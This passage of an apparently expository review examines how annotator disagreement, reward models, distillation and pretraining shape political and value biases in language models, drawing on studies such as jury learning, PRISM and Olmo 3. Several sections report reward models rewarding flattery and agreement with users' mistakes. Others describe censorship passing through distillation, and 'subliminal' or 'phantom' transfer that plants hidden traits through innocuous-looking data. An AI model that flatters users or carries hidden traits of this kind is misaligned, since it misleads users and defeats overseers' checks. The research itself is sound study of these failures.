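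Collecting more labels can also help show whether disagreement comes from random mistakes. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier work on the same kind of sentence task, in which disagreement persisted as more people gave labels. If most people had been making random mistakes about one right answer, a clear favourite should have emerged. With few labels per item, developers can also misjudge how much people disagree. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) warns that this distorts estimates of the best accuracy any model could reach.

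### Alternatives to one label

The simplest alternative is to keep the whole distribution of annotators' answers. Instead of "offensive", the label becomes "60% offensive, 40% not", and the developer trains a model to predict those shares. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a research competition on learning from disagreement that scores models by how close their predicted shares are to the real ones. The shares show how large the minority is but not who is in it, so the 40% could be a random mixture of people or nearly everyone in one community.

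A second approach is to model each annotator. In one task from the same competition, a system receives an annotator's identity number and predicts that person's label. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) lists several ways to do this, such as giving each annotator a separate output or a learned list of numbers that represents their habits. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed a language model some of an annotator's labels and had it predict others. Combining the predictions for different annotators gave competitive estimates of the whole distribution of labels.

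Neither method determines whether to remove a post. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues proposed that developers make that decision by specifying the make-up of a jury. A developer might split twelve seats evenly between women and men, or between conservatives and liberals. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the post and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same make-up and takes the median result, so one unusual draw doesn't decide the outcome.

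The researchers tested the method on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. An ordinary classifier that made one prediction per comment missed individuals' ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding each person's race, gender, politics and other characteristics reduced the error to 0.81, and also identifying each person reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from modelling individuals rather than groups. The error for Black annotators fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

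Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. In the 16 usable responses, the juries were about three quarters non-white, 2.9 times the share in the original dataset, which was 74% white. They therefore didn't mirror the US population either. Many moderators had deliberately given more seats to groups that the comments targeted, a choice that the method makes visible but that someone still has to defend. The juries changed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had already divided the annotators.

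### Differences between countries and groups

Two large datasets show how much people differ over chatbot answers. Developers can also use such preferences to train a reward model. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. The researchers encouraged them to discuss personal values and controversial subjects, and recorded who gave each rating. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the data to study models adapted to individual users.

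The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. One model fell four places among Americans, another fell seven places in Asia, and a third rose seven places in Africa. Some of these shifts may be chance, since rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. But people disagreed even when they asked much the same question, such as whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small panel picks one model for everybody. In the US sample, all-male panels tended to choose models that suited the wider population less well. All-white panels chose models that did well on average but left non-white people worse off. No model was the favourite more than 45% of the time when Americans compared it with up to three others, though choosing at random among four would give only 25%.

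PRISM is a limited guide to world opinion because all its participants spoke English, and many were white, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026) criticises it for this Western bias and for a lack of diversity in values.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for a wedding toast or advice on talking to their mother, and chose among four answers to each. The answers differed in how much weight they put on religion and tradition versus reason and personal choice, and on economic and physical security versus self-expression.

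People varied widely within each country, but the countries looked similar to one another. This is consistent with the regional differences in PRISM, because wedding toasts are less politically divisive than abortion. The finding suggests that a developer who hires one panel per country and takes a majority vote within each panel would miss most of the variation on everyday requests.

The 21 models in this study varied much less than the people. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the models' lowest scores on both. That percentage is uncertain because GPT-4o classified the models' answers, and it matched human labels 80% to 91% of the time on a test set.

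This uniformity limits what labellers can express. Someone grieving may want an answer that mentions faith, but cannot choose one if every option is secular. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised that to 60%. The researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers.

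### Cost, privacy and prejudiced labellers

Keeping disagreement can be expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that dozens or even hundreds of people must label an item to give a representative picture of opinion on it. The comments in the jury study had about 540,000 labels, and a hundred labels per comment would have required nearly 11 million. A developer can save money by collecting many labels only for posts that divide people, or by predicting the missing labels, as jury learning does. But predictions can misrepresent people, especially those in small groups with little data.

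Using language models as annotators would be cheaper still, but *STABLEVAL* (2026) cites findings that they often fail to reproduce human disagreement, especially on tasks that need emotional understanding. Ignatev and colleagues had more success when they gave a model examples of each person's labels, though a developer using this method must still pay people for those labels.

Privacy is harder to protect when a dataset links opinions to personal details. The jury dataset included details such as annotators' race, gender, politics and age, and only 54 of the annotators counted in the tests were Hispanic conservative men. Somebody who knew a few facts about one of them might identify him. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, checked for personal information and banned attempts to identify participants, but they acknowledge that risks remain. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning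 annotators and adding mathematical protections that would limit how much anyone could learn about one person. They accept that this conflicts with being open about who sits on a jury.

A more basic objection is that keeping minority views also means keeping prejudiced ones. If a fifth of labellers see nothing wrong with a racist post, a distribution of labels will include their opinion alongside everyone else's. Gordon and colleagues concede that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. They reply that developers can use established methods to recruit and train suitable people, and that choosing the decision-makers openly is often better than correcting a model's decisions afterwards. Developers also don't have to act on every view they record. A company that wants to ban racial abuse can write that rule, train labellers to apply it, and use the individual labels to see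 who disagrees.

A company that uses a jury could also blame the jurors for an unpopular decision. Gordon and colleagues answer that the organisation remains responsible for what its classifier does, and recommend that it publish the jury's composition and let outsiders try different juries.

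## Preference data and reward models

Training first turns annotators' labels into scores, then uses those scores to shape the assistant's answers. A modest preference among annotators can become a strong one in the finished assistant. The scores can also favour things the annotators never considered, including political positions.

### How pairs of answers become a score

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, which the developer alters to produce a single number, the reward, instead of text. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links rewards to choices. If answers A and B to the same request have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

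P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the rewards matters. A difference of 0 means an even split, and a difference of 1 means annotators choose A 73% of the time.

The developer adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices annotators made. As in pretraining, the best fit reproduces the proportions in the data. If annotators prefer A to B in 60% of many similar comparisons, the best-fitting difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the developer keeps only the majority vote of 25 annotators for each comparison, A wins about 85% of the time and the difference rises to 1.7. If A always wins, increasing the difference keeps improving the fit, however large the difference becomes.

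### How the score changes the model

The developer then trains the assistant to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the ideal result:

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the request, y is an answer, Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. For any two answers, training multiplies the old odds of one over the other by exp(β × the difference in reward). The quantity in brackets is the scaled reward advantage.

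Suppose a model gives the more common of two answers 60% of the time, so the odds of that answer are 1.5 to 1. A scaled advantage of 1 multiplies those odds by 2.72, which raises the answer's frequency to about 80%.

| Scaled advantage of the commoner answer | Commoner answer | Rarer answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 36% | 64% |
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.41 | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% |

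If β is 1 and annotators prefer the more common answer by 60 to 40, training on their choices will raise the model's probability of giving that answer from 60% to 69%, even though it already matched their preferences. Training on the majority vote of 25 annotators for each comparison would raise it to 89%. Because the formula multiplies the old probability, a reward cannot introduce an answer that the old model would never give.

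Real training only approximates this result. The Olmo team trained directly on preference pairs, a method meant to achieve the same result without a separate reward model.

A bias in the rewards changes behaviour only if the model's own answers differ in the relevant way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an analysis of flattery, which found that training makes a model agree with users more if, among the answers it is already likely to give, those that agree tend to earn higher rewards.

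### Reward models trained only on facts

Standard preference data rewards several qualities at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy, so it is hard to tell which one produces a political lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, isolated accuracy by training reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones.

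To measure the political lean of reward models, researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In an example from MIT News, the left-leaning statement calls for a law requiring paid family leave, and the right-leaning one would leave the decision to employers. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all gave the left-leaning statements higher rewards on average. The largest model had the biggest gap, but size may not be the reason, because the models also differed in their training data and methods.

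The researchers then trained their own reward models on four datasets: facts from Wikipedia (FEVER), science questions (SciQ), questions designed to elicit false answers (TruthfulQA), and about 4,000 simple statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini. One true statement is that the British Museum is in London, and one false statement is that the Danube is the longest river in Africa. The researchers used the open model Pythia in three sizes, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and trained each size on five splits of each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and size, the models gave left-leaning statements a higher average reward than right-leaning ones.

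The gap usually grew with model size. The comparison with the smallest model is imperfect, because the researchers trained all of its parameters but only a small set of added ones for the other two. Still, *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in finished chatbots, where the larger models' answers to a German voting quiz were closer to those of left-leaning parties.

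The lean varied by topic. The gaps below combine the overall lean that Fulay and colleagues estimated with the additional lean for each topic.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truthfulness datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | Left by 0.67 | Left by 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | Left by 0.54 | Left by 0.12 |
| Renewable energy | Left by 0.86 | Left by 0.11 |
| Climate change | Left by 1.37 | Left by 0.07 |
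| Taxation | Right by 0.13 | Right by 0.03 |
| Death penalty | Left by 0.48 | Right by 0.15 |

The sizes of the gaps in the two columns can't be compared because the reward models use different scales. If β is 1, a gap of 0.23 would shift an even split between two answers to 56% and 44%. But Fulay and colleagues did not use these reward models to train an assistant, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

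### Why training on facts might produce a lean

Fulay and colleagues checked the datasets for slanted items by searching for political keywords and reviewing the matches by hand. They found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the others, and removed it before training. A separate search with GPT-3.5 also found little. Openly political items are therefore an unlikely cause, although a search based mainly on American ideas of politics could have missed some.

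The reward models might have learned stylistic cues. For example, if false statements and right-leaning ones both used the word "not" more often, a reward model that penalized "not" would also give right-leaning statements lower scores. The researchers tested this with a simple classifier that used only sequences of up to three words. On the statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini, the classifier had a political lean similar to that of the reward models, so style may explain their lean there. On the other three datasets, the classifier's lean had no clear relationship to that of the reward models. The classifier could not detect subtler features such as tone, so the test does not fully rule out style.

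The lean might come from associations already in the base model. Ceron and colleagues counted more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia. If Pythia had learned to associate left-leaning positions with reliable sources, training it to score true statements higher could also have raised its scores for those positions. Yoon Kim, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that language models learn "entangled representations", so training for one task can produce unexpected biases elsewhere. None of the study's controls tests this explanation.

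A reward model that has learned to favour true claims might also favour some positions because they rely on facts. For example, a statement in favour of renewable energy may rely on the fact that burning fossil fuels warms the planet. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues more broadly that a left-leaning bias is inevitable in models trained to follow human values.

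The results by topic support this explanation only weakly. In the reward models trained on truthfulness datasets, the gap was smaller on climate change, where the main facts are well established, than on labour unions, where the dispute is largely about values and contested economics. A real link between facts and positions also doesn't easily explain why right-leaning statements did better on the death penalty.

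The study's controls cannot separate a real link between truthfulness and political lean from associations in the base model. Researchers could separate the two by repeating the truthfulness training with base models trained on different political mixes of text. If the lean changed with the mix, associations would be the better explanation.

### What reward models inherit from base models

Christian and colleagues found evidence that a base model's associations can survive preference training, although they studied general values rather than politics. They used ten leading reward models, six based on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma, to score one-word answers to 54 prompts about the best or worst thing in the world. The answers came from psychologists' lists of words for agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships with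 others ("love", "friends").

When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models were not simply ranking certain words higher whatever the question. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens overall, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models also averaged more communion words than agency words, but by a smaller margin, 3.7 to 2.3.

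One developer trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same preferences, but the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to versions of "Love", so differences in preference data do not explain the gap. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in their next-word probabilities before any post-training, with Llama favouring words about agency and Gemma favouring words about communion.

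They then trained pairs of reward models themselves, using the same data and settings for Llama and Gemma. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome it.

That figure may not apply to other models. Reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and training on about 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with either the Gemma-based or the Llama-based models. Another developer's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed sharply after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write. The experiments also covered only short answers and one contrast between values,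 so they cannot show how much data would remove a political lean.

### Whose opinions reward models match

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 survey questions. Elle then converted each model's scores into percentages and measured how close these were to the answers of 60 demographic groups of Americans.

Overall agreement with people depended mainly on the model, but which groups the models matched best and worst was more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and tended to be further from some religious groups and people with stronger political ideologies.

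This does not necessarily conflict with the left-leaning results of Fulay and colleagues, because Elle compared whole distributions of opinion, while Fulay and colleagues compared average scores for opposing statements. Comparing distributions also affects which groups appear close to a model. A reward model that gives all the answers similar scores produces nearly equal percentages, so it will match a divided group better than a united one, whatever either group believes.

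Elle also tested the models for stereotypes. One model consistently scored stereotyped sentences higher than sentences that contradicted the stereotype, while others had no clear preference. Adding a description of a demographic group to the prompt barely moved the scores toward that group's opinions, so a developer cannot rely on prompts to correct a reward model. Most of the data dates from 2024, and newer reward models may respond better.

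### Length, flattery and confidence

Reward models also have non-political biases that can make answers less impartial. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, four of them among the best available. The fifth, an older one, favoured long answers. Several newer ones favoured short answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. When the researchers made correct answers to maths problems much longer, these models became more likely to prefer a shorter wrong answer. Such a model could also penalise an answer that is longer because it explains both sides of a dispute.

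All five reward models also favoured agreement with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model had answered correctly without any suggestion, the models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found that for about 30% to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistaken view, reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the view than to answers that corrected it. Training on such rewards could lead an assistant to tell liberals and conservatives what each wants to hear.

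The reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. This penalty mainly affects an assistant's tone when a question has a known answer, but a similar penalty on contested claims would discourage it from saying that the evidence is uncertain.

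Fein and colleagues reduced a reward model's biases about length and doubt by finding and removing the direction in its internal activity that tracked each one. Accuracy on a general test hardly changed. The method did not work for flattery, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), fixing one bias can also worsen another. The paper cites work in which a model trained to exploit either length or flattery became worse on both.

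### When models write the labels and answers

Developers often replace human annotators with a language model told to follow written principles. This removes the need for a representative pool of people, but the model may not apply the principles faithfully. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma chose between answers under the principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which explicitly discourage flattery. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still rewarded flattery.

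*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models trained on text from the judge itself or a related model, a bias that is especially hard to detect on subjective questions. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores, too, correlated with how closely an answer resembled a particular language model's writing. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. An assistant trained on these scores could learn to write like that model without giving better answers.

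In distillation, a "teacher" model writes example answers used to train a "student" model, so a slant can pass more directly from one to the other. *R1dacted* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that avoided answering many politically sensitive questions or gave stock replies favourable to China. DeepSeek had distilled R1 into six smaller models using about 800,000 examples. But on 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, the smaller models censored at most 0.30% of their answers, probably because few of the examples dealt with such subjects.

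Researchers added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned a different model on them. That model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and became more likely to censor other sensitive subjects. Its scores on maths and science tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the censorship.

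### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some traits pass from one model to another through text that never mentions them, so removing censored answers from a dataset may not stop a model from learning the censorship. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this kind of transfer in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model to love a particular animal and then had it continue lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes acquired the same preference. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a later version of the experiment in which a model chose "cat" in 3.1% of its answers before training and 91.1% afterwards. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference chose it 2.9% of the time.

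The preference can also appear in other contexts. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes student models that mention owls when answering everyday questions, after learning from a teacher model with a preference for owls.

The original explanation is that the teacher and student start from the same base model, so small changes that make the student's numbers more like the teacher's can also make its other answers more similar. Another explanation focuses on the few tokens where teachers with different preferences would choose differently.

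Subliminal learning is unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the usual method worked meaningfully in only one of four models, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the size of the effect varied widely with how researchers trained the teacher model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters.

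*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a related method that needs no specially written text. Researchers take ordinary preference pairs and keep only those where a biased model favours the chosen answer more strongly than an unbiased model does. Training a model on these pairs passes on the bias, though someone who inspected them one at a time might find nothing wrong.

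In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) provide more realistic evidence by using correct answers to reasoning and science questions instead of numbers. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when that helped it reach a goal, and another to avoid the risk. Both versions answered the same questions, and they then trained student models, built on other base models, on the correct answers. In simulated workplace decisions, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 59% of the time when trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers, and 31% of the time when trained on the harm-accepting teacher's. For IBM's Granite, the figures were 52% and 28%.

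The two teachers would have made different choices on about 2% of the tokens in the answers. Leaving these tokens out of training reduced the gap from 28 to 20 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23 to 10 for Granite. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect. A smaller gap appeared even when the students wrote their own answers and the teachers only scored them.

The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of another model, Mistral Small, and one of their three students hardly changed. Tang and Yen deliberately gave their teachers opposite dispositions, so the differences between ordinary teachers may be smaller. They did not test political views. Researchers could test for them by training one teacher to lean left and another to lean right, having both answer maths questions, and comparing their students' answers on taxes or immigration.

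## Whether bias comes from pretraining or from later training

Christian and colleagues found that reward models kept some of their base models' values even after training on identical preferences. Researchers disagree about whether political slant persists in the same way. Some think the pretraining corpus sets a model's slant and later training hardly changes it, while others think base models are close to neutral and post-training creates the slant. The answer matters to developers because rebalancing trillions of tokens of web text is a very different job from editing a few million example answers.

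One reason to attribute bias to pretraining is that it uses most of the data and computing power. In a revised version of their study, Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between the positions in training documents and those that models took, and most of the base models already showed this pattern. But the data used in later training lean the same way as the pretraining data, so the correlation can't show which stage produced the bias. For Olmo 3, they counted 1.8 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the main pretraining corpus, 6.3 in the fine-tuning examples and 4.5 in the preference data.

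The argument that bias comes from post-training relies on comparing the same model at different stages of training. *Value Drifts* (2025) gives an example in which a model's response to a question about immigration moved from neutral to supportive during post-training. That study deliberately left out pretraining, so it cannot show which stage matters more.

### Seven pairs of base and chat models

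Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with the chat models that the same companies made from them. Three of the pairs came from Western companies and four from Chinese ones, and they tested each in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt described a dispute between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the other country blames a navigation error. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries and averaged the results over both orders of the names.

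They measured each preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

log-odds for China = log(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

A score of 0 means an even split. A score of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and −1 means the same odds against it. Each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had a 46% chance of choosing China, and the chat version had a 95% chance (log-odds of −0.15 and +2.91). The other Chinese models changed much less.

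| Model | Company | Base model | Chat model | Chat model's odds for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | 18 to 1 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | 1.2 to 1 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.5 to 1 |

All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04 points. Six of the seven families, all but Yi, therefore moved towards their maker's side. That description is loose, because the count covers only attitudes to China. The French model Mistral moved against China, but it also disfavoured France in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when prompted in French (+0.45).

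Qwen's preference did not depend on knowledge of real countries. Among invented names, it favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least. An instruction to be neutral reduced its preference for China by about half. When Qwen could write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, its score fell to +0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1. The direction of Qwen's preference is therefore well supported, but its size depends on how the model has to answer.

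The evidence for a general pattern is weaker. If each family were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A test that also used the sizes of the changes gave p = 0.032, but Qwen's large change has a lot of influence on that result because there are only seven families. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, while Baichuan and GLM ended near neutral.

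GLM's base model was also unlike the others. Its preferences varied far more between countries, and post-training reduced that variation instead of increasing it. Bladon and Bent suspect that its developer had already trained it on instructions, which would mean it was not a true base model. Without GLM, the count is five out of six, and a result at least that extreme would occur by chance 22% of the time.

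### Why a base model can look neutral

A base model may score close to zero because it has no preference, or because the test fails to detect one. Most of the base models answered in the required format, giving at least 99% of their probability to the letters A and B. Mistral's base model gave them only 0.04%, so its score is little evidence of whether it has a preference. But a model can also answer A or B regardless of the question. A model that always favoured A would score exactly zero, because the researchers averaged the results from both orders of the country names.

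Bladon and Bent reply that the test can measure preferences in the Qwen family because it detected a strong one in Qwen's chat model. That result doesn't show that the test also works on the base model. Bladon and Bent accept that post-training may sometimes reveal an existing bias instead of creating one.

A questionnaire can make a base model look balanced when its answers are merely unstable, and *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) suggests that this is a serious problem. The study gave more than thirty models ten questions about values from a European survey, each in 5,760 versions that varied the language, the order of the answers and small details of formatting. Only seven models, all of them post-trained, gave their most common answer more than 40% of the time on average. Random choice among five answers would give about 20%.

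Putting example answers in the prompt can help researchers test base models for political bias. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that Llama and OLMo base models did not answer "yes" or "no" to political questions without examples. With examples, the researchers could compare base and post-trained versions on seven questions. Post-training had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the direction of the bias on several, including one about stay-at-home parenting. This result fits poorly with attributing bias to either pretraining or later training alone, since a base model had measurable leanings and post-training changed some of them.

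### Values at each stage of Olmo 3's training

Bladon and Bent could not tell which part of post-training changed their models, because the companies disclose too little. Olmo 3's intermediate versions are public, so in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* Sun, Conmy and Engels could follow 265 values, from trauma responsiveness to luxury, through its training. They gave each version about 44,000 requests that pitted one value against another, had a language model score the answers, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to rank the values.

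The ranking changed most during fine-tuning on ordinary assistant answers and during preference training. An earlier round of fine-tuning, on examples of step-by-step reasoning, changed it less. Reinforcement learning, the final stage, changed it least, perhaps because it used only tasks whose answers software can check. Fine-tuning strengthened values related to safety, such as suitability for a user's age, but preference training weakened them again.

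The researchers also tried to predict these changes from the data alone. For each preference pair, they measured how the model's internal activity differed between the preferred and rejected answers, then how closely that difference matched each value. The predicted changes had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual ones. But most of the change came from Olmo refusing fewer requests, so the method may have detected little else.

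Predictions for other datasets were less reliable. In one set of preference pairs, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, yet training on the pairs made the model less safe. Even the preferred answers were less safe than what the model would have written without that training. A developer who only compared the two answers in each pair would have expected the model to become safer.

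The study shows when Olmo's values changed, but not how much its corpus contributed to the final ranking. Researchers would need to train another Olmo on a different corpus, with the same post-training, to measure that contribution. Many of the values also have little to do with politics.

### How well models predict party texts

Researchers can avoid questionnaires by measuring how well a model predicts political text. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, did this with five base models and their chat versions, using speeches and manifestos in 37 languages. They measured perplexity, which for a text t of L tokens is

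perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P(t))

where P(t) is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The method works on base models because predicting text is what pretraining teaches them to do.

The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B on European Parliament proceedings from 2009 to 2011. Lower figures mean the model predicted a group's speeches better.

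| Political group | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Socialists and Democrats | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy (Eurosceptic right) | 17.9 | 20.5 |
| European United Left | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Liberals | 20.6 | 23.8 |
| Greens | 21.0 | 24.4 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Members outside any group | 21.7 | 25.2 |

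Post-training raised perplexity by about 15% for every group and left the groups' ranking almost unchanged. The correlation between base and chat perplexities across the groups was 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the model family. Lerner and Yvon conclude that unequal treatment of parties comes from pretraining and that post-training hardly affects it.

The models predicted the two largest groups well, but they did almost as well on a Eurosceptic group and worse on the Greens, so the differences do not follow a simple line from left to right. The pattern was clearer for party manifestos. The researchers ranked five families of parties in ten languages by how easily the models predicted their manifestos, giving 4 points to the easiest and 0 to the hardest. For every model, social democrats averaged at least 3.0, while nationalist and radical right parties averaged no more than 0.8.

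Perplexity measures how familiar a text is to a model, not whether the model's answers would support it. A model can easily predict a slogan that its answers would oppose. A party's speeches may also be hard to predict because they use unusual names or a distinctive style. The effect still has practical consequences, because the chat models tended to produce worse translations of speeches that were harder for their base models to predict.

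The near-perfect correlation is also weaker evidence against post-training as a source of bias than it looks. Most words in a speech express no political position, and post-training is unlikely to change how predictable they are relative to one another. Post-training could therefore reverse a chat model's position on immigration with little effect on the perplexity of a whole speech. Comparing pairs of sentences that differ only in their position, such as "taxes should rise" and "taxes should fall", would be a more sensitive test.

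### Experiments that change one stage

Some researchers have changed the data at one stage of training and kept the rest the same. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the post-training data. They took survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and built 11 training sets in which the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 100%. They did the same for groups that differed in education and religion, then trained three base models on these sets.

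Post-training could make a model side almost entirely with either party. Depending on the mixture it was fine-tuned on, Llama 3.1 8B sided with Democrats on between 0% and 99% of the questions where its answer matched one party's majority. The models generally exaggerated the imbalance in their data when they answered directly, but much less when they reasoned first. Their answers to questions not covered in training shifted in the same direction, but less.

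Further fine-tuning on a balanced set removed the preference, but preference training on a balanced set left it almost unchanged. These experiments show that post-training can create a political slant, but they do not show how much slant an ordinary developer's data creates, because the training sets contained only opinion questions.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied how AI systems behave by varying the pretraining corpus and giving every model the same post-training. In one version of the corpus, about 1% of the text was extra documents about AI systems that act safely. The base model trained on this version chose harmful actions in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for the ordinary base model. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 9% and 34%.

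Effects of pretraining can therefore survive later training, but not all of them did. Extra documents about badly behaved AI raised the base model's share of harmful choices from 45% to 51%. After post-training, however, that model made fewer harmful choices than the one trained without those documents. The researchers suggest that more examples of bad behaviour early in training may make such behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

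Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo and T5, on each of two sets of instructions, and repeated each combination three times with different random settings. They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment by whether its description mentions survival or death.

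Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping the models by base scored 0.10 and grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.03, so even the stronger influence was modest. The base models, OLMo and T5, differ in design and size as well as pretraining data, so the data may not explain the whole difference. The main experiment also used a light form of fine-tuning and no preference training, which probably reduced the effect of the later stages.

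### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things. A corpus could lean left on welfare and contain no consistent view about a dispute between Indonesia and Canada. Post-training could then leave the lean on welfare unchanged while creating a preference for one of the two countries. Evidence about refusals or cognitive biases does not show where either of these biases comes from.

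A base model can also be neutral on average without being impartial in any one text it writes. It learns to imitate both government newspapers and their critics, and which it resembles depends on how the prompt begins. Post-training teaches it to answer as one consistent assistant. The corpus may therefore determine which views are available, while post-training determines which of them the assistant usually expresses.

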